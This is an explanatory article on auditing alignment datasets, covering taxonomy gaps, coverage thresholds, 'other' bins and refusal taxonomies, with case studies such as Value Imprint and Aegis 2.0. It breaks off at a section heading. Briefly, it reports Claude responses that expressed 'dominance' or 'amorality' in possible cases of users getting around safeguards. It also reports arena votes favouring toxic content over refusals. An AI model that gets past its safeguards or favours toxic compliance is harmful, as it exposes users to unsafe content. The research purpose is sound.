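# Detecting what a taxonomy leaves out in audits of alignment datasets

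## What does it mean for a taxonomy to leave something out?

An alignment dataset is a collection of texts that developers use to train or test a language model's helpfulness, safety or values. It may contain instructions with sample answers, or harmful requests that a model should refuse. Many alignment datasets contain preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a judge (usually a person, sometimes another model) preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to train a model towards the kind of response the judges preferred. Professional workforces produce this data for the most popular models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

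*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on language-model safety that appeared between 2018 and 2024. The smallest holds 40 handwritten prompts that test whether a model will produce hate speech. The largest holds 21.5 million multiple-choice questions, which a program built from people's answers to an international survey of values. Nobody can read 21.5 million questions, so anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a dataset needs a summary of its contents.

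The usual way to summarize a dataset starts with a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories with a definition for each. A human or machine annotator reads each item and labels it with a category. In a coverage audit, auditors then count the labels to see which categories have many items and which have few. Some taxonomies sort every item along several axes. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, has 8 categories for where a risk came from, 14 for how the agent failed and 10 for the harm that followed. A taxonomy can therefore lack a whole axis as well as a single category.

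### What coverage counts

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, gave coverage a formal definition. They had tables in mind, such as records of criminal defendants, but the definition carries over to labelled text. A category is covered if at least τ items match it, where τ (tau) is a threshold that the auditor sets. As a rule of thumb they suggest about 30. The headline figure of an audit is then a simple share:

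coverage = (listed categories with at least τ items) ÷ (all listed categories)

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 prompts for testing a model's safety. Its auditors sort them into twelve named categories (violence, weapons, self-harm, sexual content, hate speech, harassment, fraud, cybercrime, illegal drugs, privacy violations, political misinformation and dangerous medical advice) and a catch-all, or residual bin, labeled "other". The named categories receive 9,600 prompts, with at least 150 in each, and the remaining 400 go into "other". With τ at 30, coverage is 12 out of 12, or 100%.

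Suppose a safety team would want to distinguish fifteen kinds of harmful request, and the auditors have listed twelve. Their list covers 80% of the kinds. If there are twenty-four kinds, it covers half. The auditors would report 100% in both cases, because the numerator and denominator count only the twelve listed kinds. Adding a thousand prompts of a thirteenth kind would not lower the figure.

Leaving out a category could even raise the measured coverage of the listed ones. Under forced choice, annotators must assign every item to a named category, including prompts of an unlisted kind. A category with 20 genuine items and 15 misfits then passes a threshold of 30, and the auditor records it as covered even though it has too few genuine items.

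A tougher standard does not help, because it applies only to groups that somebody has already named. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of such measures, works through an example with a threshold of 100 per group and describes a stricter measure called representation rate, but both have this limitation. Asudeh and colleagues state that a human expert must first choose the "attributes of interest" and rule out unrealistic combinations, such as a teenager with a graduate degree. The algorithms then search within that choice for combinations with few examples. This search is hard because combinations multiply quickly (the three axes of *ATBench* allow 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120), but it does not test whether the expert chose the right attributes.

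### Gaps in the data and gaps in the scheme

Readers can easily confuse whether the taxonomy lists a kind of item with whether the dataset contains it. Treating these as separate questions gives four cases.

| | The dataset holds plenty | The dataset holds few or none |
|---|---|---|
| The taxonomy lists this kind | Covered. The count shows it. | Gap in the data. The count shows a low number or a zero. |
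| The taxonomy does not list it | Gap in the scheme. The items sit under a wrong label or in "other", and the count does not show them as a kind. | Gap in both. Neither the count nor the items themselves point to it. |

An ordinary audit covers only the top row. In the bottom left, the dataset contains unmapped items, which are items that no category definition truly covers, whatever label an annotator gave them. An auditor who reads those items closely may notice what they have in common. In the bottom right, the dataset contains no such items, so the auditor needs information from outside it.

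*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) applies six harm categories to safety data in several languages and counts how many categories have native coverage in each, meaning coverage from text that originated in the language. French and Swahili each have four, and Hausa has two. For self-harm in Hausa, the audit found no resources, not even translated or synthetic ones. This gap in the data is serious because a person in distress may use idiom that a translated dataset never captures. But the auditors could find it only because self-harm was one of their six categories. The table would not show a gap for a harm that Hausa speakers recognise but the six categories omit.

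The same holds for reviews of whole fields. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of their 144 datasets were in English only. They could find this because they recorded language as one of 23 pieces of information about each dataset.

Gaps in a taxonomy often come from how it was written. Kong (2026) observes in *Child Safety in Generative AI* that many safety taxonomies are top-down, taking their risk categories from a regulatory or theoretical framework. This gives them structure and consistency, but it has also led to concern that they miss failures that appear only once a system is in use.

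### Value Imprint, an audit with a fixed scheme

In *Value Imprint*, a well-documented audit of this top-down kind, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which human values RLHF datasets contain. They first searched nine journals, mostly of philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value" and collected 2,361 pieces. After they removed duplicates and articles that were inaccessible, unsuitable or off topic, 120 remained. They identified the dominant value in each article and grouped similar values into seven categories.

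Five annotators then applied the seven categories to 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 preference pairs that Anthropic released. They labeled each item with the one value they judged dominant.

| Value | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom/knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty/accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility/tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
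| Empathy/helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being/peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice/human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier that assigns one of the seven values to a text. They ran it on all of HH-RLHF and on two other datasets, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons (19,578 texts) and Alpaca GPT-4 (52,002 texts). Wisdom/knowledge was the most common value in all three, with about 34% of HH-RLHF, 67% of Alpaca and 78% of WebGPT. Justice and rights was the least common, with 1.76%, 0.17% and 0.04% respectively.

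The audit does well at finding gaps in the data. At a threshold of 30 items per category, the hand-labelled sample has full coverage, since its smallest category holds 203. WebGPT does not, because only about eight of its 19,578 texts (0.04%) are about justice and rights. That gap would matter to anyone planning to train a model on WebGPT alone.

Most obviously, the design could not have found an eighth value. The seven counts in the table add up to exactly 6,501, so every item received one of the seven values. The classifier also always returns one of the seven, whichever scores highest. In the paper's formal set-up, the seven categories stand for "the set of all possible human value labels". An item that expressed some other value, or no value at all, would still have been counted under one of the seven.

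The quality checks do not rule out this problem. Before the main work, all five annotators labelled the same 200 items with high agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a later check of 500 of the classifier's labels, humans judged 84% correct. These results show that people and the model could apply the scheme consistently, but careful annotators who share a codebook can also agree on the least bad label for an item that fits none of its categories.

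Obi and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred response suggests redefining the word "woman". They report this item under civility/tolerance, while pointing out that its content is unethical. The label is defensible if it only identifies which value is at stake. But the 495 items under civility then include both responses that uphold the value and at least some that violate it, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two. All seven categories are named after good things, so the taxonomy has no category for contempt or deceit.

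Later work on overlapping data suggests that such entries would not have stayed empty. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had a language model name the values in each response without giving it a list to choose from. Their data pooled HH-RLHF with three other preference datasets. The values they chose to study included humor (5,211 pairs), deception (1,780) and violence (637), none of which is among the seven. Human annotators checked a sample of the deception pairs and confirmed the label in 97% of cases. The counts cover the whole pool, so they do not show how many of these pairs come from HH-RLHF. Arora and colleagues also define a value differently from the earlier study, as a trait that shows in the assistant's response.

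The literature search also limited the taxonomy. Philosophers who write about human values mostly write about values worth having. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,307 distinct values from the responses of Anthropic's Claude models in 308,210 real conversations with people. These included rare and undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which pointed to possible cases of users getting around the model's safeguards. A search for "human value" in ethics journals is unlikely to produce either as a category. Value Imprint's seven categories do give a large place to values to do with knowledge and reasoning, which Huang and colleagues note that few of the established value frameworks they examined had room for.

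Obi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They describe their focus as mainly Western, say that the scheme will not work for code or mathematics, and accept that a different taxonomy might lead to a different reading of the same data. They also hoped that values missing from their literature would fit as sub-values under the seven headings. Some probably would, but the procedure doesn't test whether a given value fits, because annotators have no way to record that it doesn't.

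### Why a missing category matters

Developers can correct a shortage of data only if they can name what is missing. Using criminal records, Asudeh and colleagues found that a classifier can perform acceptably on a random test set but badly on groups with little data, and that adding data for those groups improved its performance. This worked because the table already had columns identifying the groups.

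The clearest evidence on alignment data comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which looked for recurring differences between preferred and rejected responses without specifying them in advance. In votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, it found that people tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of a response with toxic content. The team then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the corrected data. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. An audit that sorted the same votes by topic could have reported full coverage and missed this pattern.

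Not every gap does this much damage. Obi and colleagues concede that an uneven spread of values need not make a model perform badly, depending on its use, and the same is presumably true of some missing categories. A dataset for testing a coding assistant may lose little without a category for medical advice. But someone has to notice a gap before anyone can judge whether it is harmless.

Claims of coverage can also mislead. The auditors of the invented dataset can truthfully write that it covers all twelve of their categories, but a buyer or a regulator may well take this to mean that it covers the harms that matter. The audit provides no evidence of that. The coverage figure doesn't account for the 400 prompts in "other", which ought to raise questions, or for any unmapped prompts among the 9,600 that received a named category.

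Later studies can also reuse an audit's labels. *Labels have Human Values* (2026), a study of how to model subjective judgments, takes its value classes for HH-RLHF directly from the Value Imprint annotations, so it also misses whatever Value Imprint's seven categories left out in 2024.

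## Is one category missing, or a whole way of sorting the data?

Value Imprint's list of seven values doesn't include humor, and it gives annotators no way to record whether a response upholds a value or violates it. Adding "humor" to the list would fix the first omission. Fixing the second would require annotators to answer another question about every item in the dataset, because no value added to the list would separate the violations from the rest.

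Humor is a missing category, so some items have no label that fits. Whether a response upholds or violates its value is a missing axis, because the audit doesn't record this difference between items even when every item has a label that fits.

### Why the "other" bin can be empty

Among the fraud prompts in the invented dataset of 10,000, one comes from a person who wants to write a phishing email. Another comes from someone who has received one and wants to know how the trick works, and a third from someone who teaches office staff to spot them. An annotator can put all three under fraud without hesitation. If the taxonomy has no axis for the user's intent, the labels don't record the difference between them, and the same is true in the other eleven categories.

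An empty residual bin suggests at most that the categories cover the one axis they belong to. A missing axis adds no items to the bin, so the residual rate can be zero no matter how many axes are missing. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a missing axis either.

Whether a scheme is missing a category or an axis depends partly on how the auditors write it. Instead of treating intent as a separate axis, they could split each of the twelve categories by three kinds of intent and list 36 categories. The distinction still matters when looking for the omission, because a missing category leaves unmapped items that a reader might notice, while a missing axis affects the whole dataset, including items that already fit a category.

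### A test for a missing axis

Prompts differ in more ways than an audit can record, including their length and the time of day they were written. An auditor can narrow down which attributes to consider by choosing an outcome that matters, such as whether a model refuses or which response people prefer. The auditor then tests whether an attribute missing from the taxonomy still helps predict that outcome among items in the same category.

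Call the outcome Y, the unlisted attribute Z and the category T. Conditional mutual information measures how much Z adds:

I(Y;Z|T) = H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty about the outcome Y when the category T is known, and H(Y|T,Z) is the average uncertainty when the attribute Z is known too. The difference between them is never negative, and it is zero only if Z gives no further information about Y in any category.

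Suppose half the fraud prompts explain why the user is asking, and a model refuses 20% of those and 60% of the rest.

| Fraud prompts | Refused | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| With an explanation | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Without an explanation | 60% | 0.97 bits |

The remaining uncertainty averages 0.85 bits across the two groups, so knowing the group removes about 0.12 bits, or 13% of the original uncertainty. An audit that records only "fraud" would report a refusal rate of 40%, which matches neither group's rate.

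The full formula averages over all categories in proportion to their size, so it can hide an effect that occurs in only one of them. If fraud makes up a tenth of the dataset and explanations make no difference elsewhere, the total is only 0.012 bits. An auditor should therefore look at each category before averaging. The results by category also help identify what is missing. If an attribute matters only within fraud, splitting fraud into two subcategories may be enough. An attribute that matters in most categories is a better candidate for an axis.

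Small samples exaggerate how well an attribute predicts the outcome. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, even a random attribute appears to give about 1/(2n ln 2) bits of information on average, where n is the number of items in the category. That is 0.014 bits for 50 items and 0.0007 for 1,000. To check for this, the auditor can shuffle the attribute among the items in each category many times and see how often the shuffled version predicts as well as the real one.

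A positive result also doesn't establish a cause. People who explain themselves may ask for milder things. If so, the model is responding to the severity of the request, and severity is the axis to add to the taxonomy.

### What the test finds in real refusals

A regression in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react when chatbots refuse, comes close to this test. It predicted how ethically appropriate people found a response, with the category of the query among the predictors. Effects were measured by η², the share of variation in the judgments associated with a predictor. Response style had a large effect (η² = 0.219), while the user's intent had almost none (η² = 0.0004). On this evidence, an audit concerned with users' judgments needs an axis for response style more than one for intent. The ranking could easily change with another outcome, such as whether a response enabled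 harm.

A larger case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) sorted the responses in 49,938 comparisons along two explicit axes: whether the reason for holding back was ethical or technical, and whether the model refused outright or attempted the task with a disclaimer. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier reached 88% accuracy on held-out examples.

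| Response | Number | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% |

Many safety audits have a single category for refusals. Within that category, the reason for refusing gives about 0.011 bits of information about whether the response wins, calculated from Pasch's figures. This is small, partly because refusals win so rarely that there is little uncertainty to remove, but it is roughly ninety times what a random attribute would give with 5,857 refusals. Technical refusals win twice as often as ethical ones.

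Whether the model refused or added a disclaimer matters more than the reason it gave. Among responses that cite ethics, this distinction provides about 0.09 bits of information. The two axes also interact, since ethical refusals do worse than technical refusals but ethical disclaimers do better than technical disclaimers. An audit that recorded only the reason would average these opposite effects. However, these comparisons don't separate the effect of the response from the effect of the prompt. People who ask for today's gold price and people who ask how to hack a computer may vote differently for reasons unrelated to the wording of the refusal.

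### Finding an axis that nobody proposed

In both studies, a researcher had to think of the attribute before testing it. Movva and colleagues instead used a method that draws candidate attributes from the data, which is how they found the votes against refusals on LMArena.

They began with an embedding of each response, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For every preference pair, they subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. The result encodes how the two responses differ, but not in a form a person can read. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that compresses its input into a few active features and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Theirs had 32 features, of which about 4 were active for a typical pair. A positive value meant that the first response had more of the feature,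 and a negative value meant that the second did. With so few active features per pair, the network tends to learn differences that recur throughout the dataset.

For each feature, a language model read five pairs with high values and described how the responses differed. A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept only descriptions that matched the feature's values better than chance. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions met this standard.

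Movva and colleagues identify these features without looking at the votes. They call them measurable preferences, meaning differences between responses about which the dataset could reveal a preference. An expressed preference is a feature that also predicts which response people chose. To find these, the team fitted a logistic regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in response length. The regression resembles the test for a missing axis. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the comparison holds the prompt's topic fixed without anyone having to label it.

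The method was applied to seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, a collection of Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the Tulu 3 mixture. The table gives one expressed preference from each of the first five.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of an answer | 23% | −14 points |
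| PRISM | No personal opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | 13% | −34 points |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | 10% | +7 points |

Bold type, deflection and slang can appear in a response on almost any subject, so an audit by topic would miss them.

Some axes concern the annotators as well as the text. In Community Alignment, people generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but the team estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. The strength of this preference also varied with age, gender and education. An audit that records nothing about who made each choice would report a general preference for lists and miss the minority.

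### How much the features capture

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model, which learns directly from the full text and can pick up patterns that nobody has described. They measured predictive accuracy by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. When calculated for each dataset and then averaged, the features' improvement over guessing was 67% of the reward model's. The features achieved 84% of the improvement available from the embeddings, so most of the shortfall arose before the compression into 32 features.

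The results varied widely by dataset. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, the dataset at the center of Value Imprint. These 32 features therefore do not describe most of what guides the choices in HH-RLHF. Part of the gap may come from leaving out the prompt. When the team let the embeddings of prompt and response interact, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

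Community Alignment allows a different check because some of its annotators explained their choices in writing, and the autoencoder had no access to those explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The difference is large, but the second figure suggests that many explanations are vague enough to match almost any feature.

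A real pattern can mislead an auditor. Annotators strongly disfavored responses that emphasized sustainability, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. They present their features as correlations and as starting points for reading the data. An auditor who added an axis for environmental attitudes would have misread a preference for relevant answers as a view about the environment.

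The number of features also does not indicate how many axes exist. On Community Alignment, setting the number of features to 32 produced 24 distinct features with reliable descriptions, and setting it to 128 produced 72. The team preferred 32 because 128 brought more repetition and did not improve prediction.

### An attribute that never varies

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were given the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the method found different features in the two datasets. In PRISM, the responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed in content, for example between practical steps and advice about mindset. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the developers produced the responses. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models, while for Community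 Alignment one model wrote four responses together and was told to make their values diverse.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give their reason for this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about which values a chatbot's answers should reflect. They measured values on two axes used in international surveys, one from secular to traditional and the other from self-expression to survival, meaning economic and physical security. In English, all 21 models they tested leaned towards the secular and self-expressive ends.

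When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases, and at least one stressed survival in 30%. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the request named neither axis. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard methods struggled to teach models a preference for traditional or survival values from PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models but did not vary enough.

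If every response to a question about grief is secular, annotators never choose between a secular answer and a religious one, so no number of votes can show which they prefer. The formula gives the same result, because I(Y;Z|T) can't exceed H(Z|T), the uncertainty about the attribute, which is zero when the attribute has only one value. An auditor could not have discovered the secular–traditional axis from such data. Zhang and colleagues knew to look for it because social scientists had already found it in surveys of people.

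Methods that compare the two responses in a pair also can't detect a missing axis for user intent. Both responses share a prompt, so intent cancels out in the subtraction, even if it varies widely across the dataset. Movva and colleagues removed non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers, so their results can't reveal a missing axis for language or correctness either. A set of harmful prompts without responses would need a different method.

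### Refusals as a hard case

The history of refusal taxonomies shows how difficult this diagnosis can be. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (December 2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues reviewed the existing schemes and found that they concentrated on what a model should not do, such as help with crime or produce hate speech, and had little place for what a model cannot do. But researchers had studied unanswerable questions separately, and a 2024 scheme by Brahman and colleagues already covered incomplete and unsupported requests.

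To build a broader scheme, von Recum and colleagues combined the published categories with a reading of refusals in public training data. The result has 16 categories. One is for responses that are not refusals, and seven concern what a model should not do:

- instructions from the developer
- the law
- hazardous information
- intellectual property
- privacy
- explicit or offensive content
- an exception for transforming text that the user supplies

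The remaining eight concern what it cannot do:

- formats it cannot handle, such as images
- skills it lacks
- events after its training data ends
- facts that nobody knows
- facts absent from its training data
- context the user has not given
- personal opinions it does not have
- questions with a false premise

Annotators also had an "unclear" label for refusals that needed a later look.

The earlier schemes seem at first to have been missing categories. When a chatbot refuses a request by saying it cannot draw, a list of harms has no category for that reason. Annotators would have put such refusals in "other", and new labels would have covered them.

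But von Recum and colleagues noticed that some refusals belong on both the "should not" and the "cannot" side. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model should not produce it and could not if it tried. They concluded that no set of intuitive categories could avoid such overlaps, and let annotators give a refusal several labels. Of 8,650 refusals, about 27% received more than one label, though many of these may combine labels from the same side. The true share could be higher, because a language model had suggested labels in advance and annotators' progress was measured by the number of items they completed.

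The mixed cases suggest that the taxonomy is missing two axes. Each request raises two separate yes-or-no questions: whether the model is allowed to do it and whether it is able to. A single list forces a choice between the two questions. Pasch's rule that any mention of ethics takes precedence keeps the labels consistent but discards the technical reason. That loses little when counting ethical refusals, but it would matter to a developer who plans to give the model image generation, because the technical barrier would disappear and only the ethical one would remain.

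Separate axes would not have removed all the difficulty. When four annotators independently labelled 501 varied refusals, all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Many models had declined without giving a reason, so annotators had to guess it from the request.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer example of a missing axis in the same field. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, they observed that the 2024 scheme recorded why models refuse but not how they word the refusal. Every refusal has some wording, so this omission could never have caused responses to be put in an "other" bin. Their scheme has separate layers for the action, the reason and the wording, and they applied it to 3,200 responses from 16 models to requests in 14 harm categories.

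The wording varied both between and within those categories. When models refused requests about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of the refusals condemned the request as wrong, which could deepen the distress of someone already ashamed. An audit that sorted responses only by topic and action would count a condemning refusal and a sympathetic one as the same success. Li and colleagues also found that their own scheme was missing one category, for the 2% of cases in which a safety filter blocked the request before the model could answer, so they set those cases aside.

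### Adding a label or relabelling everything

To add a category, auditors write a definition and reread the items that might belong to it. In the invented dataset, they would start with the 400 prompts in "other" and then check the neighboring categories for prompts that don't fit, but most of the existing labels would stay the same.

Adding an axis means labeling all 10,000 prompts again, and the coverage figure may change even though the data has not. Suppose the new axis has three kinds of intent. If the 150 prompts in the smallest category split 70%, 20% and 10%, the three groups contain 105, 30 and 15 prompts. With a threshold of 30, the last group is not covered. A dataset that covers all twelve categories could cover well under 100% of the 36 combinations of category and intent.

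Language models make the relabelling affordable, but their accuracy varies from one label to the next. Li and colleagues coded 100 responses by hand and had GPT-5.5 label all 3,200. On the hand-coded responses, it matched the human label 95% of the time for the action and 81% of the time for "normative suggestion", in which the model recommends something morally better than what the user requested. Claude Opus 4.8, which they also tried, found only 6 of the 20 cases that people had identified. An auditor measuring how often chatbots make such suggestions could get very different results depending on which model did the labelling.

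## What does the "other" category reveal?

The 400 prompts in the invented dataset's "other" bin are an obvious place to look for missing categories, though some of them probably fit a named category, and some prompts that fit none are probably labeled fraud or harassment. How much an auditor can learn from the bin depends on its design and on how reliably the annotators used it.

### Ways to design the bin

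Suppose an annotator reaches two prompts that are hard to categorize. One asks the model to reproduce a whole chapter of a recent novel, which is a copyright problem that none of the taxonomy's twelve categories covers. The other says only "do the same for my neighbor", with no earlier conversation to explain it, so the annotator can't tell whether it belongs under harassment or privacy violations, or is harmless.

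Under forced choice, as in Value Imprint, both prompts would go under named categories, perhaps fraud and harassment.

A bare "other" label keeps the two prompts out of the named categories but mixes them together. *GLiGuard*, a small safety classifier that Mozilla.ai documents, has a list that names thirteen kinds of harm and ends with "other" and "benign". Anyone who finds 400 items under "other" has to reread them all to learn why they are there.

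Separate bins for uncovered and unclear items make the counts easier to interpret, because many uncovered items suggest a missing category, while many unclear items suggest that the data lacks context or that the definitions are vague. Annotators can also give their reason in free text. A note such as "copies a published book" is a rough candidate category. Writing notes takes time, though, so annotators in a hurry may choose a poorly fitting category instead.

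Some axes need no "other" category. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, rules out a "none of the above" option when the answers form a natural progression. Similarly, an axis that grades severity as low, medium or high already covers every level of severity, although annotators may still need "unclear".

### Aegis 2.0 and its nine added categories

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) extends a taxonomy of harms using an "other" category with free text. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, was building a dataset to train guard models, which check chatbot conversations for unsafe content. Of the dataset's 34,248 samples, people labeled 29,048 and a language model wrote the other 5,200 as examples of refusals. The prompts came from four existing collections, including HH-RLHF.

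The taxonomy has twelve core categories: hate, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, threats, harassment, profanity, suicide and self-harm, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, privacy, and criminal planning or confessions. Ghosh and colleagues started from the categories that existing safety taxonomies had in common. This makes comparison easier, but the core list will also lack any harm that all those taxonomies omit.

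Annotators could give a text several categories. If a text was harmful but fitted none of the twelve categories, they chose "Other" and then picked from a set of suggested extra hazards or described the hazard in their own words, with an explanation. If they were unsure whether a text was harmful, they chose a separate label, "Needs Caution".

Twelve annotators did the work, with at least three labeling each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. The team then standardized the free-text descriptions into nine fine-grained categories:

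- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorized advice
- politics, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision making
- malware
- manipulation

Ghosh and colleagues say little about how they got from the descriptions to this list. They don't report how many descriptions the annotators wrote, or how often annotators picked a suggested hazard instead. They also don't report who merged the descriptions, what rule they followed, or how many descriptions didn't fit any of the nine categories. The 74% agreement is for all the labeling, so it doesn't show whether annotators agreed about when to use "Other".

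An earlier paper on the project, *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), listed 132 items under "Other", about 0.5% of the items in its table of categories. Its taxonomy already had nine subcategories under "Other", and eight of them reappear in the 2025 list, where manipulation replaced economic harm. If the 132 items include all nine subcategories, each has fewer than 15 items on average, below the threshold of 30 in the invented audit. Ghosh and colleagues call the added categories sparse.

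It is therefore hard to tell whether the annotators described hazards that nobody on the team had thought of or mostly picked from the team's suggestions. Their instructions also linked to examples of "Other" categories.

The earlier paper gives the same agreement figure and the same 86,736 annotations, but for 26,541 items. The later dataset has 29,048 items, and three labels for each would total 87,144, so both figures probably describe the earlier version.

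### Where else uncovered harms could go

The breadth of the criminal planning category in Aegis probably helped keep the "Other" category small. Its definition mentions theft, kidnapping and financial crimes, so an annotator could reasonably have put a request for help with fraud or malware there. Criminal planning was the largest harm category in the 2024 counts, with 2,979 items.

The taxonomy also has a "Needs Caution" label, which had 3,461 items in 2024, about 26 times as many as "Other". It was mainly for texts that might or might not be harmful, but the instructions also told annotators to use it when they lacked the context to decide which label applied, or when neither "Safe" nor "Other" was possible. Some harms that the taxonomy didn't cover could therefore have ended up there. The team treated every "Needs Caution" item as safe when training the guard models in the 2025 paper,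 so if the label did contain such harms, the models would have learned to let similar content through.

### Did the added categories help?

Ghosh and colleagues tested the nine categories by training two versions of a guard model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions used the same samples with the same safe and unsafe labels, but the first had only the core list, with the nine categories merged back into "Other", and the second had the full list. The table gives each version's F1 score for detecting harmful content. F1 combines the share of harmful items that the model flags with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful, and a perfect score is 1.

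| Test | Core list | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation set, prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| WildGuard, responses | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Average with refusals added to the training data | 0.813 | 0.808 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a more detailed taxonomy improves the basic judgment of whether content is safe. They attribute the gain to risks such as phishing and malware, which are common in the WildGuard data but absent from the core list. Yet more than half of the total gain came from XSTest, and performance on the OpenAI set got worse. Once the team added the 5,200 refusals to the training data, the core list did slightly better on average. The benefit of the extra categories seems small and dependent on the rest of the training data.

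The experiment also doesn't test the free-text method, though Ghosh and colleagues present the result as evidence for letting annotators write their own categories. A team that had copied the same nine categories from another taxonomy and labeled the items the same way would have trained the same model.

### A different check on WildGuardMix

The same paper looks for gaps in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset of about 92,000 samples with no labels for the type of harm. The team ran a topic model, which groups similar texts and describes each group by its typical words. They report that WildGuardMix has little on child sexual abuse or on suicide and self-harm.

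These are gaps in the data, since both subjects were already among the twelve core categories. Free text in an "other" bin can also point to a gap in the scheme. (A topic model can help with that too, if the auditor uses it to group the binned items into candidate categories.)

The evidence for the two gaps is also incomplete. The paper's more detailed comparison lists the top five topics that are well represented in Aegis 2.0 but not in WildGuardMix: social issues, politics, relationships, music, and the dark web and piracy. Neither child abuse nor self-harm is among them. WildGuardMix has more than Aegis 2.0 on subjects such as the environment and personal finance. These are subjects rather than harms, so someone would have to read the texts to decide whether any of them needs a new category.

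### Why the residual rate misstates the gap

In the invented dataset, annotators put 400 of 10,000 prompts in "other", a residual rate of 4%. That rate matches the share of prompts the taxonomy fails to cover only if annotators put every unmapped prompt in "other" and nothing else, or if they happen to wrongly include as many prompts as they miss.

Let p be the true share of unmapped items. Let s, the sensitivity, be the share of unmapped items that annotators put in "other". Let f, the false-other rate, be the share of properly covered items that they put there by mistake. The observed residual rate r is then

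r = ps + (1 − p)f

The first term is the unmapped items in the bin, and the second is the covered items there. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose annotators recognize 30% of unmapped prompts and wrongly bin 2% of covered ones. Then p = (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.30 − 0.02), or about 7.1%. The 10,000 prompts divide up like this:

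| | In "other" | Under a named category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmapped | 214 | 500 | 714 |
| Covered | 186 | 9,100 | 9,286 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Nearly half of the 400 prompts in the "other" category are there by mistake. Of the 714 unmapped prompts, 500 are outside that category, so an auditor would miss them even after reading every prompt in "other" without error.

The estimate of p, the unmapped share, depends heavily on s. With r at 4% and f at 2%, p would be 3.4% if sensitivity were 60%, and 25% if it were 10%. The estimate also depends on f. If annotators wrongly put 4% of covered prompts in "other", those errors would account for the whole category, and p would be zero.

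### The bin is not a random sample

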